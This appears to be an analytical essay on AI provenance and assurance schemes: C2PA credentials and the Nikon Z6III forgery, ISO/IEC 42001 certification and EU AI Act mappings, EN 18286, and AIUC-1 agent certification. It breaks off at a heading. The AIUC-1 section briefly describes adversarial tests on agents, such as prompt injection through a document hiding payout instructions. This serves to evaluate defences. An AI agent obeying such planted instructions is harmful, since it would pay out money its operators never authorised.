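The EU's marking duty does not require anyone to join C2PA. But in June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practice for complying with it. Slaughter and May list digitally signed metadata among the code's measures, and Content Credentials are an obvious way to supply it. Companies that follow the code therefore have a reason to adopt the standard whether or not their customers want it.

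A provider can satisfy the EU's marking duty even if every platform deletes its mark, which would be an example of Bromley and Powell's gap between means and ends. California's law goes further by requiring platforms, according to CalMatters, to look for provenance data that follows "widely adopted specifications" from an established standards body. This wording makes C2PA's adoption legally important, because the more companies use its standard, the harder it will be for a platform to argue that the law doesn't cover that standard.

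Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that only state authorities can enforce the Californian law, so a person harmed by an unmarked fake cannot sue under it. On 12 August 2026, ten days after the law's first duties began, Indicator reported that it had found detectors for only six of thirteen AI companies and had fooled all but one of those detectors. Some of the thirteen companies may be too small for the law to cover.

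### The Nikon Z6III and the flying pug

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs. About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken.

The Z6III can overlay two exposures to make one image, and it let users choose the first from the memory card. Horshack inserted a card with a picture taken on another camera, which had no signing certificate. He took the second exposure with the lens cap on, which added only a black frame. The Z6III signed the result, which passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes. Horshack later converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format, and the Z6III signed that too.

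The camera had applied a genuine signature to an image that did not come from its sensor, so he did not have to break any cryptography.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for it. Genuine photographs lost their credentials along with the forgeries, and Nikon told customers they could no longer use the credentials as proof of origin. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the revocation had limited effect. A camera could go on signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service. The available checking tools also did not look for revoked certificates by default, so the pug image still passed unless the user turned that check on.

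Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could. He asked the developers of one open-source checking tool to turn the revocation check on by default. When DigiNotar failed, browser makers could protect people by updating their own browsers, but Nikon did not control the software others used to check its signatures.

Horshack's forgeries show that a reader who saw "valid" was relying on the camera's software, the certificate and the settings of the checking tool, and could not inspect any of them. The forgeries were demonstrations, so they are not evidence of harm to the public.

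### What C2PA's critics object to

In June 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a commentary called "Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security". Rubinlake's *Digital Provenance* cites it as a warning against expecting more security from provenance systems than they can deliver, and adds that a record of origin does not make content accurate or complete. This is consistent with C2PA's own definition, which covers only a file's history. C2PA's supporters are less careful. The Content Authenticity Initiative looks forward to a future in which "verifiable context" defends truth, which a reader could easily take to mean that a credential certifies the content.

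Neal Krawetz, a specialist in image forensics, objects to the design itself. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue that the specifications fall short and are not ready for high-stakes uses. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, but the paper lists one member at the NSA, which had published its guidance on credentials the year before. C2PA's conformance programme addresses part of this criticism by setting a minimum level of security for products. It cannot fix a weakness in the specifications, because a product that followed them correctly could pass and still have that weakness.

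Apple, which sells an alternative, similarly argues that C2PA systems sign too late, after software has processed the picture, and that a failure anywhere in the chain of edits is invisible to the viewer (Apple, 2026). In September 2026 it introduced Reference Image, an optional mode on the iPhone 18 Pro in which the camera sensor signs the raw pixels before any other software can process them. Apple's timestamp service also establishes the earliest and latest times the phone could have taken the photograph, so the record does not depend on the phone's clock.

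Apple has an obvious commercial interest, but the Nikon case supports its point about late signing. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) calls the new method the most reliable yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory directs the human-rights organisation WITNESS and helped write C2PA's assessment of possible harms, so he is not a natural opponent of the consortium. He notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks catch a photograph of a screen. Reference Image also does not label AI-generated videos, and it requires everyone to trust one company's servers and signature, whereas C2PA lets many companies sign.

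Privacy is the other main concern. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), treats credentials as a new source of data that others can store and use, and examines how they connect to identity systems. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from a WITNESS report in which a documentary filmmaker wants to leak footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software, which asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, attaches credentials, so she risks exposing herself through a system she never thought about.

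C2PA replies that credentials are optional and that it designed them with privacy and human rights in mind. Its core specification no longer covers how to express a person's identity. A basic credential therefore need not name anyone, but the protection of people's identities now depends on whichever other specification a signer chooses. The filmmaker also had little choice about using credentials, because her distributors required the software. As laws and large customers demand credentials, fewer people will be free to decline them.

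### Do labels change what viewers believe?

C2PA expects that most people won't recognise its icon yet and advises websites to explain it nearby. Browsers displayed company names for years, but Chrome's users ignored them, so familiarity alone may not be enough. A plainly worded label on the post itself has a better chance of working. Researchers Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake, according to The Washington Post.

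A 2023 experiment by Kevin Feng and colleagues tested the fuller kind of record that C2PA provides. They showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without information about each picture's origin. The information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people came to disbelieve honest pictures too. Many honest pictures could be affected, since platforms delete records and Nikon has revoked its certificates. The experiment also showed participants the information directly, whereas YouTube's viewers had to open the description to see it.

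Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that when they put warnings on some false headlines, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable. If viewers treat AI labels the same way, patchy labelling could give them false confidence in unlabelled posts.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 images in a feed are AI-generated, and the platform labels 100 of them and none of the real ones. That leaves 900 unlabeled images, 200 of them AI-generated. A missing label should lower a viewer's estimate that an image is AI-generated only from 30% to 22%, and a viewer who takes it as proof that the image is real will be wrong more than one time in five. If the platform labels 67% of the AI-generated images, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did in March, the share of unlabeled images that are AI-generated falls to about 12%.

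That improvement may come entirely from harmless images. If 30 of the 300 images are deceptive and their makers removed the marks or used a tool that never added any, all 30 go unlabelled at either rate.

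## ISO/IEC 42001 and compliance mappings

A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation manages its AI work. Outsiders can't repeat the check because they don't see the records, whereas anyone can check the signature on a Content Credential, which describes one file. Certified companies use the certificate to reassure customers. Some also use it with compliance mappings to imply a much bigger claim, that they already meet much of the EU AI Act.

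### What the standard requires and what auditors examine

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It follows the same outline as the management-system standards for quality (ISO 9001), the environment (ISO 14001) and information security (ISO 27001). It requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, train its staff, audit itself and correct faults. The organisation also has to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society.

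An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls on subjects such as data quality and testing. An organisation chooses the controls that suit its risks and explains in writing why it left out the others, so two firms can hold the same certificate with different controls in place.

An auditor assessing a company that sells software for ranking job applicants would read its risk assessment, interview engineers and look at a sample of test records, but would not have to test the software. The company's own target might be to wrongly reject no more than 15% of qualified applicants. Suppose that out of 1,000 qualified applicants, 900 are under 50 and 100 are older. If the software wrongly rejects 10% of the younger applicants and 40% of the older ones, it wrongly rejects 130 people in total, or 13%, and the company meets its target.

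A good auditor would ask whether the company had considered age in its impact assessment. But ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate, either overall or for any group. If the company had recorded the disparity, given its reasons for accepting it and followed its own procedures, the auditor might have no grounds to refuse the certificate. The company could also replace the underlying model between audits and stay certified, as long as it followed its change procedure.

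The cloud provider AWS was certified to ISO/IEC 42001 in November 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several companies. Its first surveillance audit, a year later, produced no findings, which is evidence that AWS runs its processes as the standard requires. But a bank that builds a chatbot on Bedrock would still have to find out how often its chosen model gives wrong answers.

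### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

Certifiers of AI management systems must meet the same general ISO requirements as other certifiers. In July 2025, ISO and IEC added a standard specifically for them, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) describes as supplementing those requirements. According to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), it covers auditors' skills, independence, confidentiality and procedures. One person seldom has all the technical, legal and ethical knowledge the work needs, so a certifier needs a team that has it collectively.

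BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked auditors. It noted that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance and that many of them were AI developers. BSI also sells certification, so it gains if buyers insist on accredited certifiers, though its concern about independence is reasonable. By then, certifiers had been issuing ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for months, including one to AWS and one from BSI to KPMG Australia.

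ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to audits of a management system against ISO/IEC 42001, though Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, a British accountancy body, warned that people sometimes assume it applies to every kind of AI audit. It should make auditors more competent, but their clients still pay them, and even an excellent auditor can only check what ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

### Who gets certified, and why

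It is hard to say how many organisations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 management-system standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, 676,232 for ISO 14001 and 96,709 for ISO 27001, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. Most evidence of adoption therefore comes from announcements, such as one from BSI about certifying Saudi Arabia's standards body.

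The reasons for adopting ISO/IEC 42001 are clearer. BSI's *ISO/IEC 27001 certified?*, which is sales material, makes mainly commercial arguments. It says that purchasing departments already expect ISO 27001 and will come to expect something similar for AI, and that firms with ISO 27001 have already done much of the groundwork. BSI adds that after an AI incident, a certified firm can show that it had identified risks and put governance in place.

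BSI also cites a rise in documented AI incidents, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024, as a reason to get certified, but it gives no figures on whether certified firms have fewer incidents.

In BSI's 2025 survey, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't validate a tool. If those leaders treat it as though it did, they will trust a tool more without evidence that anyone has validated it.

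### How someone makes a mapping

To map one text to another, an analyst splits both into separate requirements, looks for the nearest match to each one, rates how close the match is, and often adds up a score. Each step depends on the analyst's judgment.

A compliance mapping can link requirements that call for different things. Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping*, a table from a seller of compliance software, links this duty to an ISO/IEC 42001 control called "reporting of concerns". That control is about giving people a way to raise concerns within the organisation, so a firm could satisfy it without ever telling an authority that its product had injured someone.

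Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), three BSI employees who audit or develop AI certification, instead left the space beside Article 73 blank in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*. CEN-CENELEC evidently shared their view. Its *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of a new European standard, adapts ISO's text on reporting concerns for an optional staff channel and deals with serious incidents in a separate clause.

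### Three duties in the AI Act and their nearest ISO text

A mapping can also lose details of the AI Act's requirements for risk management, data and accuracy, which apply to high-risk systems such as hiring software.

| AI Act | Nearest text in ISO/IEC 42001 | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9: manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test it against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Clause 6.1: assess and treat AI risks, and assess impacts on people | Proof from tests that each product's remaining risk is acceptable |
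| Article 10: use data that is relevant and sufficiently representative of the people affected, and examine it for bias | Annex A.7: controls on data quality, origin and preparation | Fixed criteria for the data, and the duty itself if the firm leaves a control out |
| Article 15: reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and state the accuracy in the instructions | Annex A.6 and clause 9.1: test AI systems and monitor performance | The duty for the product to reach a suitable level and to disclose it |

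All three rows also lose legal force. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but an authority can fine the company.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the European Commission's in-house scientists, explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the people its products affect. This contrast is slightly overstated for ISO/IEC 42001, which does require an assessment of effects on people. But the standard gives the organisation much more freedom than the Act does in deciding how to act on the results.

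The Act does not set a numerical limit for accuracy either, and the Joint Research Centre accepts that no general standard could set one for every system. But the Act adds a duty to justify the chosen level in terms of the people affected. The company that ranks job applicants would have to check whether its training data included enough older people and whether its tests detected the higher error rate for them. A target of 15% for all applicants combined would be difficult to defend.

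### Does ISO/IEC 42001 cover 70–80% of the Act?

In *ISO 42001 vs EU AI Act*, Joe Braidwood, chief executive of the compliance-software company GLACIS, claims that the standard covers about that much of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but he does not explain how he reached the figure. He compares six areas and rates four as "high alignment" and two as "partial alignment".

Those ratings total 83% if a partial match counts as half and 67% if it counts as nothing. Braidwood says his percentage covers Articles 9 to 15, but his detailed comparison leaves out Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Counting that article as a gap would lower the totals to 71% and 57%.

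Some of his matches are also questionable. He matches the Act's data requirements to clause 6.2, on organisational objectives, whereas Naderi and colleagues point to the data controls in Annex A.7. He calls automatic logging the largest gap, which his company's product fills, but he compares logging with a general clause on monitoring. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on event logs that would have been a closer match, so mappings can understate the overlap as well as exaggerate it.

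The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers 39.5% of EU AI Act* (2026) gives barely half of Braidwood's figure for the same two texts. It counts 17 of 43 "controls" as covered. These controls seem to be whole articles, so a long article full of technical duties counts the same as a short one. They also include duties for organisations that only use AI. The company notes that the share of the Act that ISO/IEC 42001 covers differs from the share of ISO/IEC 42001 that the Act covers. It sells the full list of matches and gaps for $299. It also reports examining 88 candidate links and rejecting none, but its table includes a doubtful match between serious-incident reports and a staff channel.

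The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 are not aligned with the quality management system the EU AI Act requires. Commission scientists Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* that the international standards then under consideration partially covered the proposed requirements. The Commission has not given its own percentage for the overlap, but both views are compatible with a large overlap in wording, because two texts can prescribe many of the same procedures for different purposes.

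### Why Europe wrote its own standard

Many people expected ISO/IEC 42001 to become the official route to compliance with the EU AI Act. A month after ISO published the standard, the law firm DLA Piper predicted in *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) that European standards bodies would adopt it as a harmonised standard. Companies that followed it would then have had a presumption of conformity, as medical device makers do.

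In May 2024, the EU's AI Office indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the AI Act, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that by September the responsible European committee had started work on its own quality management standard and had declined to develop two others, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC.

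The result, EN 18286, defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It applies to a defined set of AI systems, and a supplier must keep evidence for each one. The 2025 draft includes a table of matching clauses in ISO/IEC 42001. The table lists no match for the regulatory compliance strategy or for any of the chapter on operating and monitoring products. Naderi and colleagues similarly find high overlap in governance and the weakest match in product controls.

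CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the July publication of EN 18286 as the first standard supporting the EU AI Act. A harmonised standard confers a presumption of conformity only once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal. The EU cited EN 18286 on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) had already described the standard on 23 July as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", although BSI staff had told a webinar audience two days earlier that the citation was still to come.

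BSI's phrase is also too broad, because the draft's annex links EN 18286 mainly to Article 17, on quality management, and to monitoring after sale. Risk management, data and accuracy each have a separate standard. The company with the hiring software could fully comply with EN 18286 and still have no presumption that its error rates are acceptable.

Companies without high-risk products can also use EN 18286, but Naderi and colleagues warn that for them the certified "quality" could become almost an empty statement, because most of the duties that define it would not apply.

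The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A type of system already on the market by the date that applies to it can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly.

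Even after that, most suppliers in the listed uses will assess themselves. According to the new regulation, outside bodies currently have a role there only for biometric systems. Naderi and colleagues nevertheless included a slide stating that any supplier or user of a high-risk system would need a third-party assessment, which exaggerates the demand for BSI's services. For hiring software, a voluntary certificate may be the only outside check a buyer sees.

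### What a chain of mappings loses

A vendor may rely on several mappings in a row. It might hold a certificate for one standard, then use a mapping from that standard to ISO/IEC 42001, another from ISO/IEC 42001 to EN 18286, and finally the annex that links EN 18286 to the Act. (AIUC-1, a startup's standard for AI agents, also comes with mappings.) If each of the three mappings kept 90% of the requirements and the losses were independent, about 73% would remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

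The losses from the three mappings seem likely to overlap, because a duty to test a product or notify an authority is hard to express as a general management process. If each mapping loses ten of 100 requirements, 90 survive when all three lose the same ten, but only 70 survive when each loses a different ten. Overlap would therefore raise the final percentage, but the same kind of duty would be missing from every mapping.

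Measuring coverage as a percentage of text also gives every requirement equal weight. Suppose that meeting all 100 requirements would prevent 50 injuries a year, and that ten requirements on product testing account for 30 of those. If a mapping omits only those ten, it covers 90% of the text, but the remaining requirements would prevent only 20 of the 50 injuries. The certified firm also may not have adopted every control that the mapping counts.

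No published study seems to have tested a mapping against incidents, and neither Braidwood nor The Art of Service offers incident data. Researchers could start by asking reviewers which requirements of the Act would have prevented each of a set of documented AI failures, then checking how often the mapping had marked those requirements as covered. The reviewers would have to work without seeing the mapping and avoid the hindsight that makes it easy to find a broken rule after every payment-card breach. Even a good result would only show that the mapping had picked out relevant requirements. To learn whether certified firms have fewer failures, researchers would have to compare them with similar uncertified firms.

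### Do management-system certificates change results?

Researchers have made that comparison for older standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive than similar companies that did not, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Some of the growth may be due to selection, since companies that expect new customers have more reason to get certified. The small change in injuries is less surprising because ISO 9001 is not a safety standard.

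The most encouraging evidence comes from *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005), which examined more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. Those certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for facilities choosing whether to join. ISO 14001 sets no limit on emissions, so a management-system standard can apparently help even without requiring a level of performance. But these facilities also had legal limits and government inspectors, and certification might do less where a firm sets its own targets.

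The average hides differences between certified firms. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that certified facilities that had put ISO 14001 into practice thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that had done so weakly, but a buyer sees the same certificate from both.

In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that much of the management system was ceremonial, with documents and procedures that served outside expectations more than daily work. Nine cases can't show how common this is, and the interviews didn't measure pollution. But ceremonial adoption may explain why Aravind and Christmann found such differences among facilities that had all passed an audit.

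Researchers have more often studied why firms adopt ISO 27001 and whether it benefits them financially than whether it prevents breaches. The British government's survey on Cyber Essentials found gaps in basic controls at some ISO 27001-certified organizations, but it did not count breaches.

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for similar studies, and its effects will be harder to measure. Potoski and Prakash had emissions data for both certified and uncertified facilities. No comparable data exist on biased rankings or wrong answers from AI systems, though incident reports under the AI Act may eventually provide some.

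### What mappings are good for

Mappings do help companies with a real problem. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes firms that don't know which of many AI frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. A company that treated each framework separately would write several versions of the same policy and collect the same test results repeatedly, which would leave its staff less time to fix products.

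The clause on recording faults and corrections in the draft of EN 18286 is identical to part of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company could use one set of records for both. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* concludes that most organisations can adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them. In a 2026 regulation, EU lawmakers also call for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of other product laws, to avoid duplicate testing and paperwork.

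A mapping can also show a company what it still has to do. Aulbach (2026), in *Building EU AI Act Compliance with prEN 18286 and ISO 42001*, recommends first comparing existing policies with the new requirements. Aulbach's employer, Schellman, sells audits, but the advice is sound if whoever does the comparison is willing to leave blanks. The blank beside Article 73 in BSI's table would prompt the hiring-software company to decide who calls the authorities after a serious incident. The Art of Service's mapping, which links Article 73 to the staff channel, could lead the same company to believe it had already decided.

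## AIUC-1: a startup's standard for AI agents

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires tests in which someone tries to make the agent fail. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an older standard, an auditor can certify a company without testing its software. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in San Francisco, writes AIUC-1, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. Its founders argue that the insurance will keep AIUC from certifying agents too easily, because the resulting claims would cost it money.

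AIUC launched on 23 July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani helped run METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Kvist predicted that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030. The company has since raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

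AIUC is selling to businesses that face a gap in insurance coverage. Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so a company whose agent leaks customer data may not know whether its policy covers the loss. Trout (2026) writes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks altogether. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC but did the research before joining.

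### What AIUC-1 covers

Kvist said in a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Underwriting Superintelligence*, that AIUC had met more than 500 people at companies deploying AI to find out what worried them. The resulting standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) notes that AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added controls for agents that speak.

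The requirements include technical safeguards, such as a filter that checks an agent's answers against its source documents, and procedures, such as a plan for what to do when the agent fails. Kvist said people found it fairly easy to agree on the text, partly because much of it concerns disclosure. A hospital and a retailer can read the same report and reach different decisions. Disclosure helps buyers who read the report, but many software buyers never opened the SOC 2 reports they had asked for.

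### From scope to insurance policy

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that answers an airline's customers and issues refunds. Certifying the agent involves the vendor, AIUC, an audit firm and possibly an insurer.

| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Vendor | Chooses which agent to certify, with which tools and data |
| Gap review | AIUC | Compares the agent and its documents with the standard |
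| Fixes | Vendor, with AIUC's help | Adds missing safeguards and policies |
| Adversarial tests | AIUC | Attacks the agent, usually in several rounds |
| Audit | Audit firm | Examines the evidence and writes the report |
| Certificate | AIUC | Lasts one year |
| Retests | AIUC | Take place every quarter |
| Insurance (optional) | AIUC and an insurer | AIUC designs the policy and the insurer pays claims |

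AIUC says it can do the gap review within 24 hours, and uses it to set a price. Kvist said the podcast host Nathan Labenz's guess that certification costs five to six figures was broadly correct. AIUC's largest client at the time needed only a few hours of its engineers' work, while one with two or three employees needed much more help.

AIUC draws on a database of past failures for its tests, including Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy. A tester might tell the refund agent about a policy that does not exist, or upload a document with hidden instructions to pay out, a trick called prompt injection. Mindgard says there are more than 5,000 scenarios, but that many are versions of the same attack, for example in different languages.

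The audit firm then reviews the evidence. Sensiba, one of these firms, says auditors must look at the code, settings and logs of the agent in use. The whole process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

To stay certified, a vendor has to go through the quarterly retests. Mindgard, which sells testing software and so benefits if vendors worry about failing, found no published procedure for what happens if an agent fails a retest, such as how long the vendor has to fix it. A buyer who sees a valid certificate therefore can't be sure the agent passed its latest test.

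### Who accredits the auditors?

Published accounts disagree about who accredits AIUC-1's auditors. An anonymous wiki, ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, names the American accreditor ANAB as the body responsible for AIUC-1. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, and Mindgard both say that AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

The audit firms' announcements support Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. Schellman describes itself as ANAB-accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 and, separately, as the first "authorized auditor" of AIUC-1. Coalfire (2026) announced provisional accreditation for AIUC's own certification programme in May. Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation in November. The wiki probably confused Schellman's accreditation for one standard with its authorisation for the other.

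AIUC decides who may audit against its standard, and AIUC-1's status depends on AIUC's own authority. The auditors also do less than an ISO certifier. They collect evidence and write reports, but AIUC issues the certificate.

### How AIUC borrowed credibility

AIUC had no track record when it launched and gained credibility largely by association with people and organisations that buyers already trusted. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, reported mixed reactions from startup founders.

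Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, named Anthropic, the law firm Orrick, Stanford, the Cloud Security Alliance, MIT and the research organisation MITRE when it announced its certificate in May. Anthropic was listed as a former employer of AIUC's founders, although Dattani says Anthropic's deputy security chief has also advised on the standard. KPMG's announcement cited a consortium of more than 250 security leaders, up from the figure of more than 60 that Schellman's chief executive gave in February. The growth shows security executives' interest in AIUC-1, and their advice may well have improved it, but they could comment on a draft without knowing whether certified agents cause less harm.

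Several contributors are also customers. ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, announced in February that it was the first company with insurance backed by AIUC-1. It also notes in its own guide that it is a technical contributor to the standard. A company that builds voice agents can give useful advice because it knows how they fail, but it would also benefit from requirements that it can meet more easily than its competitors can.

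AIUC-1 also comes with mappings to better-known texts. Goldman describes it as drawing on the EU AI Act, a risk-management framework from the American standards agency NIST, and ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. The mapping to ATLAS helps testers decide which attacks to try. Readers may take the mapping to the AI Act to mean that certified companies comply with it, but Mindgard warns that an AIUC-1 certificate does not by itself demonstrate compliance.

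The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that keeps a public registry of cloud providers' security assessments, lent its name to AIUC-1 and publicized it. An article on the alliance's site has the same text as Schellman's explainer, so a buyer who found both might mistake one auditor's description of a service it sells for two independent opinions.

Many certified companies were the first of their kind to be certified. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms, Fieldguide the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform", according to Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. If the categories are narrow enough, almost every early adopter can be first in one. These announcements show adoption, but none compares certified agents' failures with those of other agents.

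### The joint offering with the AICPA

AIUC's most valuable endorsement came from the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. On 19 October 2026 the two announced what they called the "first comprehensive, independent review of business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the review combines a SOC 2 report with AIUC-1.

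The combination makes some sense because a SOC 2 auditor can check who has access to the airline's customer records, while AIUC can test whether a stranger can talk the refund agent into revealing them. The pairing also helps AIUC-1 reach purchasing departments, which already ask for SOC 2 and may add the new certificate to their forms without examining it.

In both schemes the vendor picks the auditor and sets the scope, and joining the schemes does not remove this weakness. The word "independent" also overstates AIUC's separation from the vendor. AIUC is independent of the vendor's management, but it takes the vendor's fee, helps the vendor prepare and may earn money from the vendor's insurance.

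### What a 90% drop in failures means

Labenz asked the founders how much certification lowers a buyer's risk. Kvist replied that up to 25% of certain kinds of attack succeed in the first round of tests, and that AIUC often sees the failure rate drop by 90% after the vendor adds safeguards. Labenz, who told his listeners that he had invested in AIUC, did not ask about incidents after certification.

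The drop is encouraging, because certification can reduce harm by getting vendors to fix faults. But AIUC measured it with its own tests, among vendors it had helped to pass them, and attackers can use methods the tests don't cover. Suppose the tests cover 60% of the attacks an agent will meet, and the fixes cut the failure rate on those from 25% to 2.5% but leave it at 25% on the rest. The overall failure rate would then be 11.5% (0.6 × 2.5% + 0.4 × 25%), a fall of 54%, compared with 90% on the tested attacks.

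Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 25% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has a 94% chance of getting through at least once. If each attempt has a 2.5% chance, that falls to 22%, but someone who makes 100 attempts still has a 92% chance. Certification of this kind should therefore help much more against casual misuse than against a determined attacker with software that can send thousands of messages.

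Labenz raised a similar concern. He cited a paper by Nicholas Carlini and others in which human attackers eventually got past every defence they faced, and asked how AIUC avoids "security theater". Kvist said there was no single answer. AIUC adds new attacks every quarter, and the market decides how much testing is enough. The quarterly updates are an advantage over a standard that committees revise every few years. Relying on the market is less reassuring, because vendors pay for the tests and buyers may check only whether a certificate exists.

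Nobody seems to have published a comparison of incidents involving certified agents and similar uncertified ones. This is unsurprising because AIUC-1 is young, but it means the evidence that certification reduces harm is currently limited to test results.

### The founders' case for insurance

Kvist and Dattani make a serious argument that insurance can discourage a certifier from going easy on the clients who pay it. An insurer that covers an agent loses money when the agent fails, so it wants to know which agents are risky and can charge their vendors more or refuse to cover them. Vendors want cheaper insurance, which gives them a reason to improve. The insurer also has a reason to avoid requirements that prevent nothing, because needless burdens put customers off.

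Kvist contrasted this with Moody's, one of the credit-rating agencies that gave high ratings to bonds that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The companies selling the bonds paid for the ratings, and Moody's did not have to cover investors' losses. Kvist said that AIUC's stake in the insurance gives it the "skin in the game" that Moody's lacked.

Insurers also lack years of claims data on AI agents, so Dattani proposes using test results instead. Suppose the refund agent faces 100 attempted frauds a year, and each success costs $20,000. If 25% succeed, the insurer should expect to pay $500,000 a year. If 2.5% succeed, it should expect to pay $50,000 and can offer a much lower premium. But the tests measure only the success rate, so the insurer still has to estimate how often people will attack the agent and how much each success will cost.

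Even a perfectly placed insurer would want accurate certificates more than safe agents, because it can profit from a risky agent if the premium is high enough. It would also care only about losses its policies cover. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC offered up to $50 million in cover at launch. An agent that helped someone attack a power grid could do far more damage than that, mostly to people with no connection to the policy.

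Kvist acknowledged that such societal harms are not a high priority for many individual buyers. According to Zeltser, a vendor can also meet some of the requirements in this area with documents alone. Insurance would therefore do the least to correct lax certification in the part of AIUC-1 that covers harm to outsiders.

### Franklin, Underwriters Laboratories and crash tests

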